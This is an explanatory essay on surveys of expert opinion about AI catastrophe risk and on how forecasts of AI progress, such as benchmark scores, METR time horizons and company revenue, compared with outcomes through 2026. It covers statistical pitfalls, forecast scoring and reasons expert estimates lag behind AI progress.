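The MIT panel also consisted of people who work on AI's dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited its 272 members by emailing specialists, asking participants to suggest colleagues, contacting professional networks and letting people nominate themselves through a form. Members needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons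 and may then revise their answers. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For every risk, members divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The average share given to "catastrophic" was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). For false information it was 12.8%. Few members probably expected false information to kill a million people, but "catastrophic" also covered losses above $100 billion and the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that members may have had different kinds of harm in mind for the same risk.

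The panel made these estimates assuming that governments and organisations would take no further precautions specific to AI. When it assumed cost-effective precautions instead, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%.

News reports have simplified the result in different ways. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although a purely financial loss could have met the panel's definition. The Indian broadcaster NDTV mentioned the financial threshold but reported a single 10% chance of catastrophe from AI. The panel had given 18 risks at least a 10% chance each, and Saeri and colleagues never asked for the chance that at least one would occur.

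The 18 figures alone are not enough to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose each risk has a probability of 10%. If the catastrophes could only happen all together, the chance of at least one would be 10%. If they were independent, the chance of escaping all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of at least one. The real risks overlap to an unknown extent, since a system with dangerous capabilities is also a likely tool for a cyberattack.

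The panel's answers are also relevant to the difference between worries and probabilities. When Saeri and colleagues asked members to pick the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI came eighth, though it had ranked twentieth in expected severity. Reckless competition between developers shared the highest severity score but was not among the five most common picks. These differences may be partly because everyone could pick any risk, but only specialists had rated its severity.

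Experts in other subjects may say little about catastrophe because nobody asks them. In spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of a network of partner institutes. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses. More than 80% of respondents expected international AI rules to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep pace with the technology. In their summary for CFR, Brandt and Segal called what the experts agreed on "alarming".

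A headline saying that foreign policy experts are alarmed would be fair if it were about the state of regulation, but CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no question about extinction. The closest questions are about military conflict and the effects of a serious AI accident. Most respondents were also not AI specialists. Of those who gave their profession, 17% worked in AI or computer science research.

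The age of CFR's members also affected the results. When asked whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI, 46% of respondents leaned towards a few and 54% towards dozens. But 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected a few, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, who were the largest age group. If the membership had been somewhat younger, the majority might have leaned towards a few.

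Claims that experts are calm often come from the Pew Research Center's comparison of experts with the public, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 1,013 U.S. residents who had written for or presented at any of 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Of these experts, 15% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of American adults.

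In answering that question, people weigh their excitement about everyday technology against their concern. An expert who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still be more excited than concerned about better medical scans. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of AI scientists in which Luye Bao and colleagues found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

The experts were calmer than the public about some risks but not others. McClain and colleagues found that 25% of experts and 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses. But the experts were slightly more concerned than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%), and 56% of them worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the experts, 53% of the men but only 30% of the women were more excited than concerned. Pew did not weight the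 expert answers, because nobody has reliable figures for the make-up of the profession, so a different balance of men and women would have changed the headline figure.

The table sets the five surveys side by side. Quotation marks show exact wording.

| Survey | Who, and how chosen | Number | When | Question | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University College London | AI researchers; random selection from authors on arXiv | 4,260 (3,718 answered this question) | June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
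| Safety leaders | Guests at a summit on existential risk; by invitation | 59 | February 2026 | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median of 25% |
| MIT | Specialists in AI risk; by invitation, colleagues' suggestion or self-nomination | 272 (34 to 163 for each risk) | September–November 2025 | Divide 100 points among five levels of harm from each risk by 2030, assuming no new AI-specific precautions | Mean of at least 10% for catastrophe from each of 18 risks |
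| Council on Foreign Relations | Foreign policy experts; email to members and partner institutes | 362 | April–June 2026 | "By 2035, how coherent or fragmented do you expect international AI governance to be?" | More than 80% expected fragmentation |
| Pew Research Center | US authors and presenters at AI conferences, and a national panel of adults | 1,013 experts; 5,410 adults | August–October 2024 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or equally both? | 15% of experts and 51% of the public more concerned |

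The two surveys whose results sound least alarming, from University College London and Pew, are also the oldest. Their results may differ from the others partly because of what happened in AI after the summer of 2024, but nobody can separate that from the effects of surveying different people and asking different questions.

### When two figures are comparable

Two probabilities are directly comparable only when they refer to the same event, deadline and conditions. The conditions, meaning what the question tells people to assume, are easy to miss because they often appear in brackets or an introduction that news reports leave out. For example, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, whereas ESPAI's respondents could allow for government intervention.

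The safety leaders' 25% and the MIT panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities are close, so a journalist might write that two groups of experts agree on a risk of between a fifth and a quarter.

- **Event.** The safety leaders estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause. The MIT panel estimated the chance that one kind of AI risk leads to a catastrophe, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to count.
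- **Deadline.** The MIT panel's period ended in 2030, and the safety leaders' in 2100.
- **Conditions.** The MIT panel had to assume no new precautions. The safety leaders could allow for any precautions they expected.

None of the three matches, so we can't conclude anything from how close the numbers are. They are also different statistics, since MIT's figure is a mean and the safety leaders' is a median. The safety leaders' mean was 34%.

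The MIT figure still sets an upper limit. Human extinction would also count as a catastrophe under MIT's definition, so the specialists who gave 21.5% can't consistently give a higher chance of extinction from the same cause, in the same period and under the same conditions, though they could give a far lower one. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people to count, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The forecasters were different people, which probably explains some of the gap, but they were also estimating the chance of something hundreds of times deadlier.

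## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how the predictions turned out

Many of the people who estimate the risk of extinction from AI have also predicted how well it would do at mathematics, how much AI companies would earn and how widely people would use AI at work. Many of those predictions can now be checked. Most experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Their forecasts of its effects on the wider economy have been more accurate so far.

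### How to score a forecast

The usual method is the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower is better. If the event happens:

- a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 each time, so an average above 0.25 is worse than admitting ignorance. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that makes forecasts, includes human scores on one set of questions from a public test called ForecastBench. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.111 and the general public's 0.145. (The AI system did about as well as the superforecasters.)

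A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so whoever gave the second forecast may have been unlucky rather than wrong. Judging a forecaster takes many questions, preferably unrelated ones. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will probably beat their forecasts for mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so three bad scores may come from one mistake.

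Only forecasts with known outcomes count towards an expert's track record. An expert who expects human-level AI in 2045 is not yet right or wrong. If the expert later moves the date to 2035, the new date is also untested. A prediction that AI will "transform work in the coming years" can never be scored, because nobody could say when it had failed.

### What the LEAP panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 to collect forecasts that researchers could later score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. About once a month, the experts, a group of superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing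 in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

Not every panel member answers every round. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports in *Wave 2* (2025) that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second round. Murphy and colleagues found that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. Because LEAP returns to the same people, it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas ESPAI draws up a new list of researchers for each round.

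The table gives some of the median expert's forecasts from the summer and autumn of 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test for AI, with problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the time of the forecasts.

| Median expert forecast | 2030 | 2040 |
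|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 18% | — |
| US electricity that goes to AI | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI daily for companionship or emotional support | 15% | 30% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 20% | — |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 5% | 25% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 75% | — |
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% | 60% |

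The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

The experts generally expected faster progress than the public, whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%. They expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were talking about human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the industry, which is surprising if you think of economists as sceptics and AI company staff as enthusiasts.

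### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of LEAP's most quotable results was wrong as first published. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

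The question asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The institute chose this wording so that it could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

However, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Suppose a second panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. Both enter 26%, although the first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the second gives it none.

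Readers noticed the problem within days of publication in November 2025, and the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The correction couldn't change the answers panelists had already given. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted entering a probability by mistake, and others probably did the same, so the 23% mixes answers to two different questions. The institute replied that its main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, which is true, but this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole. Copies of the first version are still online, so it's worth checking which version a cited "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030 came from.

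### What had changed by the spring of 2026

In its eighth round, in April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question it had asked in its first round nine months earlier. Panelists predict how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, from just below electricity to just above it. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. Most individual answers changed little, with 74% staying within one level of the first answer, 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one.

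The panel also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. This time, panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, which avoids the earlier confusion. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

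LEAP's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports can easily omit. LEAP puts the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. On these figures, it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Both 2050 and the late 2050s are later than ESPAI's date of 2042 for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not. The two surveys reached different people and combined their answers in different ways.

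The third subject was METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. Since the systems fail more often as tasks get longer, METR can estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the system succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the system itself may need only a few minutes.

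When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. These dates imply a marked slowdown. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Reaching eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings. Even at the slower 2024 pace, that would take less than 15 months, so the time horizon would reach eight hours in the summer of 2027.

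AI systems may be able to complete long, tidy software tasks without being able to do research unaided. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, experts and superforecasters considered what would persuade them that AI progress was about to become three times as fast. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median probability of such an acceleration would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. They would learn little from better-than-human scores on day-long tasks, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

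### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with the state of AI in October 2026. Benjamin Todd writes a newsletter about AGI and has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025. Todd's conclusion was that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that experts had done better but were still too slow, and that only the heads of AI companies had, for the most part, been too optimistic. The table combines Todd's figures with LEAP's own. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

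| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
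| Work done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by the end of 2030, but it did so more than four years before then. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

Experts underestimated AI progress on hard programming problems, but the test was too small to measure by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the survey closed in December 2025, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out beneath the report that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the leading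 models had each solved one of them, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems if the set was the same size.

Todd also wrote that most people had expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. Three hours was the public's median forecast, while the experts' was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published its measurement of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, and the result was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was slightly below the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this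 was on track. If AI does reach six hours, the experts' median will have been much too low.

The figures for AI use at work hardly show an underestimate. LEAP gave panelists a starting figure of 2% of work hours, which Murphy and colleagues later replaced with 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6% in a newer version of the same research. A panelist who predicted 4% for the end of 2025 thus expected use to double, but from a starting point that was probably too low. The 5.7% that Todd reports is also within the range of estimates for a year earlier.

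### The famous problem expected in 2054

The largest error was in mathematics. In the ESPAI survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd compared this forecast with the events of 2026. In September, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid motion, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

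Experts whose median date was 2054 may still have thought 2026 possible. LEAP's panel gave probabilities on a similar question only a year before the Navier–Stokes result. In August and September 2025, the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. Todd gave 7% by December of that year. If mathematicians confirm the result in time for it to count, the experts' 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81.

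The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the panelists' reasons at the time. Many who gave low probabilities thought that these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and that success at school-level mathematics contests was no guide because contestants use known techniques. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem capable of such creative work "at all". Those who gave high probabilities pointed to rising benchmark scores and to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that its team was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

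But some of the low forecasts are weak evidence of what the panelists expected of AI, because they were based on the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize, and many panelists argued that this ruled out 2027 and probably 2030, whatever AI could do.

A few people did predict this. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

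### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

None of these results shows whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to believe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best attempt so far to connect forecasting accuracy with estimates of that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would resolve within two years and others only in 2100.

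The participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could win money for accuracy, but that gives no incentive on questions that won't be settled until 2100, so the institute also tried bonuses for writing explanations that others found persuasive and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

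The experts and superforecasters did not converge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, but the two groups were furthest apart on AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, which was still about five times their median for extinction caused by nuclear war.

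Few participants changed their minds in four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were carefully weighing evidence. They suggest that people looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would show they were wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

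Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they described long written exchanges with strangers identified only by username, and replies that could take more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten the argument. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not have been typical of experts generally. The original group was also unusual, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between 6% and 1% may therefore partly reflect which experts wanted to spend months discussing existential risk.

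By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
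| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we score these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But all four questions are about the same technology, so they may provide little more evidence than a single question would.

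Over all 38 questions, however, experts answering within their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, because the experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times the true amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. In both fields, the experts expected more of new technology than the superforecasters did.

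Neither group did especially well. Individual forecasters were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the present trend will continue. Those rules are hard to beat on rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still less accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

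The institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about catastrophe as the less accurate. The XPT therefore doesn't support claims that the best forecasters are alarmed or that they are calm. However, the comparison used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so it could have missed a weak relationship. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

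Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. That might be a sign of good judgement, but it might also come from a tendency to assume that others think as we do, which makes predictions more accurate for anyone whose own view is common in the group.

The record on AI progress also bears indirectly on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP's ninth round, in which panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both numbers, ignores the cases in between, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If recent events persuade this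 person that rapid progress has a 75% chance, the risk becomes 8%. Experts who have underestimated the speed of AI progress may therefore, by their own reasoning, have underestimated the danger too. However, the 2% and 10% are themselves untested forecasts.

### Forecasts that were right, and forecasts that came too early

Not all forecasts underestimated AI progress. Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their answers with the results. Their median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research. Their forecasts were too low for computer security (62%, against a result of 82%) and everyday computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and too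 high for fixing faults in real software (88% against 80.9%).

Most of these forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave a chance above 10% that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Within the group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance, so the results don't show that alarmed people make better forecasts.

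Even this group greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public anxiety, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author took part, reports a similar result for the author's own forecasts, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

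The heads of AI companies have made the boldest predictions, and some have already failed. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Yet in April 2026 the best system METR had measured had an 80% time horizon of an hour and a half, meaning that it failed more than one time in five on tasks that take people longer than that. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too early, and suggests that readers who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Events have also moved at 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress by the AI Futures Project. But *AI 2027* underestimated the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026, putting it at $38 billion when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

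Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right. They deserve credit, though "no change" is often an easy forecast to get right. They may still expect larger effects later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that, if AI progress is rapid, advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

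Todd's scorecard warrants some caution, because Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and evidence that AI is moving faster than expected supports that case. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, and most of them concern benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Epoch AI makes the same point about tests of AI research, which have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike real projects with millions of lines of code. However, the scorecard includes Todd's own misses as well as successes, and the Forecasting Research Institute independently found that experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

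Any scorecard drawn up before the deadlines will also overstate how often experts guessed too low. If experts predict that AI will score 75% on a test by 2030 and it scores 94% in 2026, they are already wrong, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until 2030. LEAP's forecast that driverless cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 may be far too high, but it can't count against the experts for another four years. The 421 forecasters' benchmark predictions for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, because that date has passed, and they turned out much closer to the truth.

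## Why expert opinion can run behind AI progress, and how to allow for it

Experts' forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Correcting the next forecast requires knowing why, because some possible causes are easy to allow for and others may not exist. There is direct evidence for two causes: surveys are old by the time people read them, and AI companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while. Some evidence also suggests that experts misjudge how fast AI's abilities grow. Narrow specialisation and the fear of sounding extreme may contribute too, but this is conjecture.

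### Old answers

AI Impacts published the latest ESPAI answers 21 months after collecting them, and O'Donovan and colleagues published theirs after about 20 months. Reviews add further delay. When the research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* in 2026, the latest large survey of experts was still ESPAI's 2023 round, so an official who read the review that spring was learning what researchers had thought in autumn 2023.

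This shows only that the published figure is out of date, since the researchers may have changed their minds a month after answering. Readers can allow for the delay by checking when people answered, which is rarely the date in the headline. The RAND review warns that even yearly assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s, and recommends tracking several indicators continuously.

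Old survey data can't be the only reason expert opinion lags behind AI progress. LEAP surveys its panel about once a month, and its experts still expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a FrontierMath score that it passed in 2026.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

AI companies finish training models months before they release them, if they release them at all. The best evidence that this distorts outsiders' estimates comes from METR, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in the computing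 power used for training was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

The result depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the blog thezvi pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models rule out that reading. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times on an index of benchmark scores when it released a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's figure on the same index was 1.9 times, with a range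 from 1.5 to 2.8, and Infobae reported that it was higher because METR had included newer models.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates, and that METR's team disagreed on some points.

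This kind of secrecy was not new. In a review of Anthropic's risk report from February, METR (2026) noted that the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of its own staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. Most AI researchers still have to wait for a release or a report.

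Lack of access can explain only a short lag. The newest of the three models had finished training weeks before METR published, and the oldest about four months before. Not knowing about such models might make an estimate a few months out of date, but it can't explain why researchers in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in 2054.

Access does not guarantee good judgement either. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Some well-placed outsiders, by contrast, underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt,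 a researcher who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Misjudged growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. METR used to estimate that its time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised 2026 measurements, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how much a quantity grows at different doubling times in 21 months, the delay between ESPAI's answers and their publication.

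| Doubling time | Doublings in 21 months | Growth in 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 ÷ 7 = 3 | 2³ = 8-fold |
| 4 months | 21 ÷ 4 = 5.25 | 2^5.25 ≈ 38-fold |
| 3.6 months | 21 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 5.8 | about 56-fold |

Suppose AI can do two-hour tasks today and could do one-hour tasks seven months ago. Someone who expects linear growth, with another hour added every seven months, will predict five-hour tasks in 21 months. Someone who expects the length to keep doubling every seven months will predict 16-hour tasks. If the doubling time drops to four months, the tasks will be 76 hours long, and even the second prediction will be nearly five times too low.

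Psychologists have found that people make the straight-line mistake even when they can see the numbers. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series and asked them to estimate a later value by intuition. One series was a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. After another five years at that rate, it would reach about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to estimate less than a tenth of the correct value, and the errors were larger when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it improved the answers.

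In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found the same error in how Americans thought about the spread of the coronavirus. Their results in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020) were more encouraging about correcting the error, since people instructed to avoid it gave higher estimates of the growth.

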